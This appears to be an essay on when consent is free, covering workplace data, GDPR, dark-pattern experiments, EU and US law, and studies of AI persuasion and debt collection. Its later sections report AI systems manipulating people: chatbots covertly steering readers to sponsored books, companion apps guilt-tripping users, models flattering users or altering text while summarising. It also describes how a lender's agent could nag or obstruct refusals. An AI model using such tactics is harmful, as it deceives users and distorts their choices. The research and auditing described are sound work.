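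Meta paused the programme later in June after sensitive data was left exposed (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described it as suspended in September, following the protests and an internal leak. The petition probably put more pressure on Meta than individual refusals could have, because a worker who signs with 1,500 others is harder to punish than one who objects alone.

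### When institutions do not have to ask

When strict rules prevent an employer from relying on its workers' consent, it may use another legal ground, such as legitimate interest, that doesn't require asking them. The employer must still show that it needs the data and that its interest outweighs theirs, and the workers can object. But they may reasonably wonder how they benefit from a rule that gives their consent little weight and still lets their employer use their data without it.

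This matters more as companies look for data to train AI. The European Commission proposed changing the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package in November 2025, and EU member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Their text would expressly let companies rely on legitimate interest, without consent, when they use personal data to develop and run AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that many AI developers already do this, though its legality is disputed.

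The same text would give people more protection from repeated requests by making a website wait at least four months after someone refuses tracking before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). None of this is law yet. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027.

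Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used their right to see the data a company holds about them to defend their rights at work. If employers can collect more data without asking, workers will depend more on being able to find out afterwards what was collected.

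### Consent to treatment, taken by an AI

A patient may depend on her hospital even more than a worker depends on her employer, yet hospitals obtain valid consent every day. The law could hardly treat hospitals as it treats employers, because an employer has other legal grounds for processing data, while a surgeon usually has no other ground for operating on a competent adult. If the imbalance made the patient's consent invalid, she could not have the operation. Medical consent can therefore be valid despite the imbalance, but the process must meet a higher standard, so that the patient gets the information she needs, can ask questions and faces no pressure from staff.

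Hospitals often handle consent to surgery badly. Surgeons commonly leave the conversation to junior doctors, who may not have enough time or knowledge of the operation to answer the patient's questions. In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2024) consider having a conversational AI obtain consent instead, by explaining the operation and answering questions beforehand. They conclude that this could have far greater benefits than current practice in at least some situations.

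Because the argument compares AI with current practice, critics would have to show that a chatbot does worse than a hurried junior doctor, not just that it sometimes makes mistakes. Other objections are harder to answer. A patient may click through the chatbot's explanation as she would through online terms, and if the chatbot leaves out a serious risk, it may be unclear who is responsible. A doctor in the room can also notice that she is confused, or that her husband is answering for her.

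Early evidence on the quality of the information chatbots provide for consent is encouraging. Decker, Trang and colleagues (2023) compared a chatbot's descriptions of the risks, benefits and alternatives of six common operations with surgeons' descriptions, and found the chatbot's more readable and more complete. They did not test whether patients understood them.

Evidence on pressure is thinner and comes from research consent, where much less is at stake. In *Inform the Uninformed*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) gave people deciding whether to join an online study either an ordinary consent form or a chatbot that took them through the form. The chatbot improved their reading of the form, made them feel more in control and narrowed the power gap they perceived between themselves and the researcher.

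That last result is good news only if refusing is safe. The chatbot changed people's sense of their own power, but not what the researcher could do to them. Likewise, the experiments on awkward requests suggest that a patient might find it easier to question a machine than a busy surgeon, but she could still have good reason to fear losing her place on a waiting list. A hospital could also reward its AI for filling operating slots. It would be safer to let the AI explain the operation and have a clinician check that the patient understands, tell her that refusing will not affect her other care, and ask for her decision.

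### Mara's bank transactions

Suppose the GDPR applied to Mara's lender, and the lender relied on her consent to read her transactions.

| Part of the test | What to ask | Mara's case |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | Does the lender have enough power over her to make refusing frightening? | Yes. It can send her debt to collectors |
| Conditionality | Did the plan depend on data it did not need? | Certainly if the lender wants the data for marketing, and probably even if it wants to set the instalments |
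| Granularity | Could she agree to the plan and refuse the data access? | No. A single yes covered everything |
| Detriment | Would refusing leave her worse off? | Yes. She would lose the $180 plan and face an expected loss of $300 |

The lender's best argument is that it needs the transactions to work out what Mara can afford. If that were true, it should rely on the contract as its legal ground instead of her consent. But its agent offered her six months and a $180 fee before seeing any transactions, which suggests that the lender could manage without them.

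The lender also could not defend itself by pointing to the credit union. The EDPB does not accept that consent is free just because another company offers an equivalent service without the data use. However, Mara's chance to borrow elsewhere could defeat a duress claim.

The lender could fix the problem by asking about the data separately and offering Mara the same plan for $180 whatever she answers. It might prefer to charge her $200 if she refuses. In a similar example from the EDPB, a bank wants to share customers' payment details for marketing, and the EDPB says their consent may not be free if the bank raises its fees for those who refuse. This is hard to reconcile with the Court's acceptance of an "appropriate fee", but the EDPB tries to do so by asking whether the fee is high enough to stop people choosing freely. An extra $20 would matter little to many borrowers, but it could pressure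 Mara to agree because she has no savings and is already behind on her debt.

### Who has to prove that refusal was free

Under contract law, Mara has to prove duress. Under Article 7 of the GDPR, the lender has to prove that she consented, and the Court of Justice requires it to show that she did so freely. Mara therefore wins under data protection law on the same unclear evidence that would defeat her duress claim.

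The lender could use its records of earlier refusals to prove that refusing was safe. If 200 late borrowers refused to share their transactions and all of them got the plan on the same day and for the same fee, that is strong evidence. If nobody refused, the reason is uncertain, and that uncertainty counts against the lender. A lender that uses an AI agent can reasonably be expected to meet this burden, since it can keep a record of every conversation and every decision that followed.

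The remedies differ too. If Mara cancelled the repayment plan for duress, the lender would still know what it had read in her transactions. If her consent to the data use was invalid, the lender must stop using her transactions and delete them, but she can keep the plan. Even if her consent was valid, she can withdraw it, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

Extending this rule to the fee and the arbitration clause might lead lenders to stop offering repayment plans, because they could rarely prove that a borrower in difficulty would have lost nothing by refusing. Giving borrowers a wider right to cancel under duress law might have the same effect. Lenders lose much less if the law makes it hard to obtain permission to read a borrower's transactions for marketing, because they can usually lend without it.

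## Checking how the choice is presented: dark patterns

A lender that has to prove consent will usually produce a record of the borrower clicking a button or typing yes. That record shows that she agreed, but not how much the layout of the choice influenced her. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" for designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a subscription that takes one click to start but can only be cancelled by phone. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019), in an early draft of *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, cite a survey of more than 11,000 popular shopping websites that found dark patterns on over 11% of them, most often on the most popular sites.

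### Auditing a request

An auditor should go through the request twice, once accepting and once refusing, and record every screen or message. Most dark patterns show up as differences between the two records.

| What to check | How to check it | What it does to someone who wants to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Count the clicks, messages and minutes needed to accept and to refuse | Costs her time, and money if charges continue meanwhile |
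| Prominence | Compare the size, colour and position of the two options | Nothing, once she finds the right button |
| Preselection | See what happens if she changes nothing | Nothing, if she notices |
| Repeated asking | Count how often the request comes back after a yes and after a no | Makes her refuse again each time |
| Urgency | Compare the deadline with the institution's records | Nothing if the deadline is false, but a real loss if the institution enforces it |
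| Guilt | Compare the wording of yes with the wording of no | Makes her uncomfortable |
| Hidden terms | Ask people who accepted what they agreed to and what it costs | Nothing, but those who accept get terms they did not expect |

Slow exits and repeated requests add to the institution's leverage because they make refusing take more time and effort. If a customer has to make a half-hour call to cancel a $15 monthly subscription and puts it off for three months, the company collects $45 that she did not want to pay, even if she knows exactly what it is doing. Preselected boxes, faint buttons and hidden terms instead catch people who overlook them, and a customer who spots them in time can refuse with no extra effort.

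The two kinds can also combine. Suppose Mara's message arrived at seven in the evening and ended, "Reply YES to protect your credit, or call us in office hours about other options," and that the arbitration clause appeared only behind a link. She can accept with one word, but to ask for anything else she has to call, and the office won't open until after the deadline. Having to call would normally be a ten-minute inconvenience, but here it leaves her with no way to negotiate. The link exploits her inattention, and "protect your credit" makes any other answer sound reckless.

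Strahilevitz (2022), in a presentation to California's privacy regulator, proposed judging dark patterns by a principle of symmetry. A company that asks "Are you sure?" when people decline would also have to ask it when they accept. If it regularly prompts users who turned location tracking off to turn it on, it would have to prompt users who have it on just as often to turn it off. If it advertises how many people took an offer, it would also have to say how many turned it down.

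The principle is easy to apply because nobody has to establish what the designer intended. It needs an exception for consequential decisions, since a lender that makes people confirm a large loan twice is protecting them. Strahilevitz also allows companies to obstruct options that few consumers would want. A company whose design has kept refusals low could exploit that exception by citing the low number as evidence that few people want to refuse. To prevent this, the auditor should find out how many people refuse when refusing is as easy as accepting.

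### Two experiments on an unwanted subscription

Companies that test their designs rarely publish the results. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) ran two experiments on large samples of American adults, weighted to match the census.

In their first experiment, participants answered questions about themselves and their attitudes to privacy. The researchers then told them, falsely, that an algorithm had found them unusually concerned about privacy, and that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan with an identity theft company. After a free trial, the plan would charge them every month unless they cancelled. Participants learned the truth only at the end.

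What they had to do to escape the plan depended on the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned them:

- The control group could simply accept or decline.
- The mild group saw "Accept and continue (recommended)", already ticked, next to "Other options". Anyone who chose other options then had to select a statement that she did not wish to protect her data or credit history.
- The aggressive group saw the same two screens, followed by up to three more about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown. Those who still declined had to confirm it on a last screen, where choosing "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

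In the control group, 11% accepted, compared with 26% of the mild group and 42% of the aggressive group. Some people gave up on the survey instead of answering, including 11% of the aggressive group. Counting them as refusals lowers the figures for the mild and aggressive groups to 25% and 37%.

The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild version produced no meaningful backlash. People rated how free they had felt to refuse, with 7 meaning perfectly free. The control group averaged 6.2, the mild group 5.8 and the aggressive group 4.7. The mild version more than doubled acceptance but barely changed how free people felt. When customers say in a survey that they felt free to refuse, the institution therefore learns very little about whether its design steered them.

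The second experiment, with 3,777 participants, measured the patterns' effects separately. Each person saw an offer of one free month of the same kind of plan, presented with zero to three of the patterns. Hiding the price in small grey print at the bottom of the page and making it harder to decline both worked especially well. Guilt-laden wording ("I don't care about protecting my data or credit history") and claims about how many others had accepted had moderate effects.

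A trick question also worked very well. After participants had made their choice, the researchers asked half of them, "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" A third of them said yes, which counted as accepting. Only half of those who said yes knew afterwards that they had accepted.

False urgency did not increase acceptance. In one version, participants saw an "ACT FAST" message saying that only three memberships remained and the offer would expire in 60 seconds. This suggests that Mara did not type yes merely because the message had a deadline. Participants who let the minute run out lost a free trial they had never asked for, while Mara expected to lose $300, so her deadline probably worked because of what the lender threatened to do when it passed.

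Raising the price from $8.99 a month to $38.99 lowered acceptance only from 19.8% to 17.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Strahilevitz concludes that design mattered far more than price. Another explanation is that participants ignored the price because they didn't expect to pay it. The first month was free, and 73.7% thought they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it. Strahilevitz thinks far fewer would really have cancelled, in which case those who wrongly expected to cancel would have paid more under the expensive plan.

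### Who is most affected

In the first experiment, less educated participants were more likely to accept when they faced dark patterns, but not in the control group. After the researchers took income and other characteristics into account, the difference remained only in the group that faced mild dark patterns.

The second experiment shows the effect more clearly.

| Education | Accepted without dark patterns | Accepted with dark patterns |
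|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 7.2% | 17.8% |
| Some college | 16.3% | 22.2% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 17.8% | 22.0% |

The design raised acceptance by 10.6 percentage points in the least educated group, against 4.2 points among graduates. Because the least educated group still accepted less often than the others in both columns, a regulator who looked only at the right-hand column might conclude that the design did them no special harm. An auditor needs each group's answers to a neutral version of the same request to find out who has been steered.

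### Cookie banners on real websites

People may behave differently in a survey than on websites they use every day. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, recruited people online and had them install a browser extension that replaced websites' cookie banners with its own. The extension showed one of six banner designs at random and applied the person's choice to the website wherever it could. Participants first visited websites the researchers had chosen, then browsed as they liked during the following week.

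With a neutral banner, people accepted all cookies 62% of the time on the assigned websites and 55% in their own browsing. Hiding the "reject all" button behind another click reduced the probability of rejection by 17.1% on the assigned websites and 9.4% in their own browsing. Putting "accept all" first raised acceptance by 2% to 3.3%, and greying out the other options raised it by less than 2%. Obstruction had a strong effect, as in the subscription experiments, while colour and order mattered much less.

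Larger and better-known firms got moderately more consent than others, which gave them a slight competitive advantage. But dark patterns did not work better for them. People were more willing to share data with sites they knew, regardless of the banner's design. This is weak evidence about power, because participants could reject cookies and still use the site, so a large website had no more leverage over them than a small one. Meta's users were in a different position when the alternative to sharing their data was a monthly fee.

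The study also shows why it is hard to interpret what people mean when they close a banner without choosing. Of the participants, 60% believed that this rejected all cookies, although the extension left their cookie settings unchanged. Participants closed more banners as the week went on. Showing banners more often did not cause this, since people who got one every ten minutes made much the same choices as people who got one an hour. *Designing Consent* (2025), a later paper from the same project, concludes that people would gain more from setting their preference once in the browser than from better banners on every site.

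### When design should invalidate a yes

Luguri and Strahilevitz proposed in a 2019 draft that the law treat a dark pattern as automatically unlawful if it more than doubles the acceptance rate of a neutral design. Above that threshold, most of the people who accepted would have refused if asked neutrally. In the first experiment, 11 in 100 people accepted the neutral version, 26 in 100 the mild dark pattern and 42 in 100 the aggressive one. The design therefore accounts for 15 of the 26 acceptances (58%) in the mild version and 31 of the 42 (74%) in the aggressive one. These percentages hold only if the dark patterns put off no one who would have accepted the neutral version.

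The rule gives a court something definite to measure, and companies already run this kind of test to increase sales. But its result depends heavily on how popular the offer already was. If 55% of people accept a neutral cookie banner, no design can double that. A banner that raised acceptance from 55% to 90% would pass despite steering 35 people in every 100, while a design that raised it from 1% to 3% would fail after steering only two. Luguri and Strahilevitz accept that the rule would miss some harmful designs, and want courts to weigh other factors as well. Those factors should include how many people the design steered and what each of them lost.

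Dark patterns can work even on people who are trying to protect themselves. In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2025) had participants choose privacy settings on a video-streaming website and instructed them to protect their privacy as much as possible. The participants understood the goal, but obstruction, preselection, confusing wording and misleading layouts still got many of them to give up private information. Nagging also worked on its own, a result that nobody had published before. These findings count against the argument, made by sceptics of regulation, that people who care about a choice will protect themselves.

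Even people who were trying to find the right setting often failed, which suggests that an attentive person can't easily escape preselection or a misleading layout. Mara was focused on saving her credit record, not on the layout of a message. When participants could see an option telling the company not to sell their data, a large majority used it, and a substantial minority overcame dark patterns to do so. If an institution's refusal rate jumps when it makes refusing easy to find, the earlier agreements deserve little weight.

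### When the interface is a conversation

Farronato and colleagues describe earlier studies in which changing the text of a cookie banner made no significant difference, presumably because people did not read it. This is little reassurance about AI agents, because a person talking to an agent has to read or listen to what it says.

An agent can reproduce nearly every pattern in the audit. It can respond to a refusal by asking for a reason, offering a discount and asking again, which is obstruction. It can say that it has already set up the plan and will start it tomorrow unless she objects, which is preselection. It can describe the lower payments at length and mention the arbitration clause only if she asks about disputes. It can also remember that she was worried about her credit record last time and bring that up in its next request, which makes the nagging more personal than a pop-up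 could.

Agents could also remove some familiar obstacles. A customer who types "cancel my subscription" shouldn't need to search five menus for the right button, but whether the agent cancels it depends on what the company built it to do.

Auditing a conversation takes more work than auditing a screen, because the agent may word the request differently each time. The auditor can have 100 test customers accept immediately and another 100 refuse immediately, then compare the transcripts. If those who accept finish after one message while those who refuse face three more attempts to change their minds, the agent obstructs customers who refuse. The auditor should also check what the agent told each group about the price and other terms before it recorded their answers.

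Kran and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to measure dark patterns in language models with DarkBench, a set of 660 prompts that they gave to 14 models from five companies. Other AI models judged the replies. The test covers six behaviours:

- favouring the developer's own products (a chatbot that recommends whatever a sponsor pays for raises a similar concern);
- encouraging the user to treat the model as a friend, so that she keeps coming back;
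- flattering her or agreeing with her mistaken beliefs;
- suggesting that the model has human feelings or experiences;
- producing harmful content;
- "sneaking", or changing the meaning of her text while supposedly only rephrasing or summarising it.

On average, the models showed the tested behaviour in 48% of cases. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and flattery the least, at 13%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and developers have replaced them. DarkBench also did not ask models to obtain consent, so the figures don't measure how often their requests for consent would have been manipulative. Sneaking is the behaviour most relevant to Mara. If she asked the lender's agent to summarise the plan, and it changed "you must take disputes to arbitration" to "we have a simple process for resolving disputes", she would be agreeing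 to something she had not understood.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes that users sent to popular companion apps. More than a third of the apps' replies used tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies led people to continue the conversation up to 14 times as much, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. A debt collector's AI agent could use the same tactics on a borrower who says no, although refusing a contract is different from saying goodbye.

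People do not always recognise when a chatbot is manipulating them. For *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), Shi and colleagues showed 34 participants manipulative and neutral chatbot replies and asked how they saw them. Participants often noticed exaggerated agreement, slanted descriptions and intrusive questions, but they sometimes took the same behaviour for ordinary help. Some held the company responsible, while others blamed the model or the user. The study is too small to show how common each reaction is, but it suggests that an institution should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its agent behaves well, because customers who mistake manipulation for help, or blame themselves, have no reason to complain.

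### What European law forbids now

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, or otherwise distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. It leaves out practices that the GDPR or the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. Mara's lender is not a platform, so it would fall under the 2005 directive instead, which prohibits misleading and aggressive practices by any business that sells to consumers. But the directive predates most of the designs in question, so courts have to decide whether its general terms cover each one.

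Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It also prohibits systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour. The distortion can be either the objective or the effect of the system, which helps in applying the prohibition when a model produced a manipulative message without anyone at the company asking for it.

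Both prohibitions apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm", which would exclude many bad consent requests. If the false deadline led Mara to pay $60 more than the credit union would have charged, a court might well find the harm too small. A regulator could answer that Article 5 also covers harm to groups, and that an agent that takes $60 from each of 100,000 borrowers takes $6 million. The preamble gives this argument some support, since it mentions harm that accumulates over time. But it is uncertain whether many small losses to different people add up to one significant harm, and a company could argue strongly that each person's loss should count separately.

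### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would close most of these gaps. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, while keeping the existing bans on misleading and aggressive practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 borrows the Digital Services Act's wording on deceptive and manipulative interfaces but applies it to every trader with an interface. Article 10 would therefore cover lenders.

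An annex to the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban some dark patterns in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to that list without new legislation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, counts ten, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. Free trials could become paid subscriptions only if the customer actively agreed, customers could cancel online in a few clicks, and they would have a right to reach a human. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for some violations across several countries.

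The proposal would also update the test for who counts as vulnerable to include people whose judgement is impaired by a serious misfortune or circumstance, which might cover someone like Mara who is behind on a debt. Article 13 would stop traders from using profiling to set prices in a way likely to harm people they know to be vulnerable. This could apply to a lender whose software charges desperate borrowers more. But the rule would apply only if the lender knew of the vulnerability "with reasonable certainty", and the lender would not have to collect extra data to find out. A lender could try to avoid the rule by scoring borrowers' willingness to pay without labelling anyone vulnerable.

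It is unclear how well the proposal would deal with AI agents. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome much of it but leave open whether it would protect consumers well enough when they deal with agents. Article 10 covers designing, organising and operating interfaces. A regulator could reasonably argue that a company operates its interface through everything its agent tells customers, but a company might reply that a single sentence written by a model is not a design. Sibony and colleagues also object that the Commission could add new digital practices to the list of banned practices but could not update the rest of the list. This could cause problems if a voice agent uses a tactic on the telephone that the list bans only on a screen.

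Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. For instance, it would give adults a way to switch off addictive features, which helps only those who look for it. The experiments by Kugler and colleagues support her general point, because they show that even people trying hard to protect themselves often fail. A stronger rule would make the protective setting the default. In the impact assessment she cites, the Commission estimates that its measures would prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including lost time.

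The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and it would not apply until 12 months after it came into force.

### Amazon Prime and American cancellation rules

American law on manipulative design has developed largely through cases about subscriptions. Many of these cases involve negative option billing, which *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines as any sales term under which a seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance. The usual example is a free trial that becomes a paid plan. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 federal law, requires online sellers that use such terms to disclose them clearly, get the customer's express informed consent before charging her, and give her a simple way to stop the charges.

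The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used that law against Amazon in 2023, accusing it of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their consent and deliberately making it hard to leave. According to the FTC, cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, a process that Amazon employees called "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to make cancelling as simple as joining and give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime, instead of one labelled "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

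The settlement addresses several items in the audit, since Amazon had to change the number of steps, the prominence of the refusal button and the button's guilt-inducing wording. But because it is a settlement, it binds only Amazon and sets no precedent for other companies.

In late 2024 the FTC also adopted a general "click to cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of the rule's costs and benefits. The court did not decide whether sellers should be free to make cancelling difficult. Bode reports in *click to cancel* that New York City announced its own version in July 2026. Elsewhere, American consumers still rely on the 2010 law, the FTC's general powers against unfair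 and deceptive practices, and whatever protections their state provides.

California's privacy law comes closest to answering whether agreement obtained by manipulation counts as consent. It provides that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent." It defines a dark pattern as an interface designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. As Strahilevitz points out, this definition does not require fraud. It can therefore cover obstruction and nagging, two of the more effective techniques, which usually involve no false statement.

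Under this definition, Mara could challenge the permission she gave to read the transactions by showing what the message did to borrowers' choices, without proving that the lender lied. She might still lose, because California's law exempts much of the financial data that federal privacy law already covers. The law also would not cancel her fee. Luguri and Strahilevitz suggest that courts could use the doctrine of undue influence to let people cancel agreements obtained through dark patterns, but that doctrine suits a trusted adviser better than an agent Mara knew was working for the lender.

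## What experiments show about AI persuasion and bargaining

Dark patterns raise acceptance through buttons, boxes and menus. An AI agent can also raise it by arguing well or bargaining hard, and researchers have begun to measure how much. In experiments by researchers at Princeton and at Google DeepMind, people lost nothing by ignoring the AI, so leverage could not explain their choices. At a Chinese lender, and in a trading experiment among Anthropic employees, the caller or negotiator changed while people's bargaining positions stayed roughly the same.

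### Steering readers towards sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book to receive after the study. The readers browsed a catalogue of about 5,500 Kindle titles, either on a search page or by talking to a chatbot. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored and promoted those books differently in each group. A participant who ignored the promotion got a different free book.

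| Group | How the software promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Put them at the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | Showed them first, with ordinary descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | Tried to talk people into choosing them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with labels | Did the same, but with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
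| Secretly persuading chatbot | Tried to talk people into choosing them while hiding its purpose | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score measures what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change how often people picked sponsored books. The rate more than doubled when the chatbot had instructions to persuade people. This effect was similar for all five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

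The chatbots praised nearly all the sponsored books, so the praise doesn't explain why some participants chose one and others did not. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book if the chatbot had attached warnings to the alternatives or described them only briefly and flatly. The models chose these tactics as each conversation developed, so Salvi and colleagues could not be sure that the tactics caused the choices.

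Outright false claims were rare. A lender's agent could steer Mara the same way, by describing the lender's plan at length and mentioning other loans only with a warning about credit checks. She would struggle to show misrepresentation, because each sentence might be true.

The warning and the labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The group with labels took part about two weeks after the group without them, so differences between the groups could have hidden a modest benefit. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but didn't realise that the chatbot's whole way of describing the books was part of the promotion.

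When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its purpose, it used milder tactics and persuaded fewer people. It still did 18 points better than the search page, and only 14.6% of its users reported noticing any bias.

### Would people keep the book once they knew?

After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books the software had promoted, and made the same offer again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that had faced persuasion, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by a non-significant 1.2 points with the search page.

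Repeating the offer tests whether a person makes the same choice once she knows how the software influenced her. The options are a book or a dollar both times, and the main change is what she knows. If she keeps the book, her choice did not depend on her not knowing about the influence, but if she switches to the dollar, it probably did. The search group gives a rough idea of how many people switch anyway, so persuasion by the chatbot seems to account for about 4 of the 5 points.

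Because people choose again once they know the facts, the measure is more useful for judging consent than a satisfaction survey like the one Walmart gave its suppliers.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction, because most people who had kept their book still wanted it afterwards. That is a fair reading, but only about a third of participants had kept their book, so the 5-point drop means that roughly one in seven of those who kept it later gave it up.

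The test could also miss some regret. A reader might wish the chatbot had shown her a better book and still prefer the one she has to a dollar. Offering her a new choice from the whole catalogue would have revealed this. But some people may also have given up a book they liked because they were annoyed at being manipulated.

An assessor could try something similar with Mara by telling her when the lender would really have sent her account to collections and asking whether she still wants the plan. Her answer would mean little unless cancelling gave her back the options she had before the message. If the credit union had since withdrawn its loan, she might keep a plan she would not have accepted with the full facts.

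### More manipulation, but not always more success

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI model changes more minds when it manipulates more often. They ran nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, investing and health.

Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one. They then learned more about the topic in one of three ways:

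- The control group turned over information cards that favoured one side.
- The non-explicit group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- The explicit group talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal, whose instructions told it to use particular manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it. They could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign, stake a bonus on their investment choices, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, but participants did not know this until the end.

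| Topic | Changes of opinion | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model did better than the cards, and about as well as each other | More people agreed to sign a petition, but donations did not differ significantly |
| Investing | Both versions did better than the cards, and the explicit version was best at strengthening views people already leaned towards | More people staked their bonus, but requests for a financial adviser did not differ significantly |
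| Health | The explicit version reversed the most opinions, while the non-explicit version strengthened fewer than the cards did | No significant differences |

The model may have done badly on health partly because the health cards were unusually good. They contained what looked like reviews from other users, whereas the investment cards summarised analysts' views. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because its safety training made it cautious.

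Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Those in India were more likely to sign up or pay in the health and policy experiments, even though the experience strengthened their existing opinions less often. These comparisons combine the experimental groups, so they may show how readily people in each country agree to such requests in general, rather than how they respond to AI. The results also suggest that people can agree without being convinced, as many of the students who handed over their phones probably did.

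The researchers used another AI model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the explicit version's replies and 8.8% of the non-explicit version's. Although the explicit version used these tactics more often, it did not change significantly more minds about policy.

One reason is that some tactics may backfire. People changed their opinions less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged other groups or made people distrust their surroundings. None of the tactics was significantly associated with people's actions. The model may also have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade someone, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

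Another likely reason is that the non-explicit version could still give people relevant arguments and answer their questions. The researchers counted every change of opinion toward the position the model was promoting, whether it came from a manipulative tactic or a good reason. An assessor therefore can't count the manipulative sentences in an agent's transcripts to estimate how many customers it misled. She also can't treat a low acceptance rate as proof that the agent behaved well, since it may have tried to manipulate people and failed.

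As in the book experiment, refusing carried no penalty, and participants who ignored the model's advice about supplements kept their whole bonus. The payments show that an AI can sometimes persuade people to risk a little money, but they don't show what happens when refusing would leave people worse off.

### AI and human debt collectors

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares AI and human callers who asked borrowers to pay after they missed a loan payment to a large Chinese online finance company. Both kinds of caller warned borrowers about the consequences of not paying and tried to get them to promise to pay. Borrowers who didn't pay faced late fees, and after 90 days the company reported the default to credit agencies. These consequences were the same whoever called, so the comparison mostly shows how well each kind of caller persuaded people.

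The company's rules created two experiments. Its AI callers kept handling nearly all repeat late borrowers who owed 300 yuan (about $42) or less in principal, while larger debts passed to human callers by the sixth day after the missed payment. Someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, so a jump in repayment at the 300-yuan line probably comes from the change of caller. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

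Repayments were lower on the AI side of the line. On the first day of calls, the gap was 4 percentage points of the amount overdue. It grew to 9 points after a month, then narrowed to 5 points after a year. The early figures probably understate the difference between AI and human callers, because AI also made the first calls in about 80% of cases just above the line.

For larger debts, the company ran a randomised experiment. It took a random tenth of the borrowers who were late for the second time and split them into two equal groups. People made all the calls to one group, while AI called the other for the first four days before people took over.

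The gap in collections between AI and human callers was 9 percentage points on the first day of calls and 12 points by day 5. It shrank to 2 points by day 10, once people were making all the calls, but was still 0.7 points after a year. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to miss each of their next twelve payments. Calls made by inexperienced staff or at weekends collected less at first too, but borrowers soon made up most or all of that difference. Choi and colleagues suggest that contact with the AI did some lasting damage to borrowers' relationship with the company.

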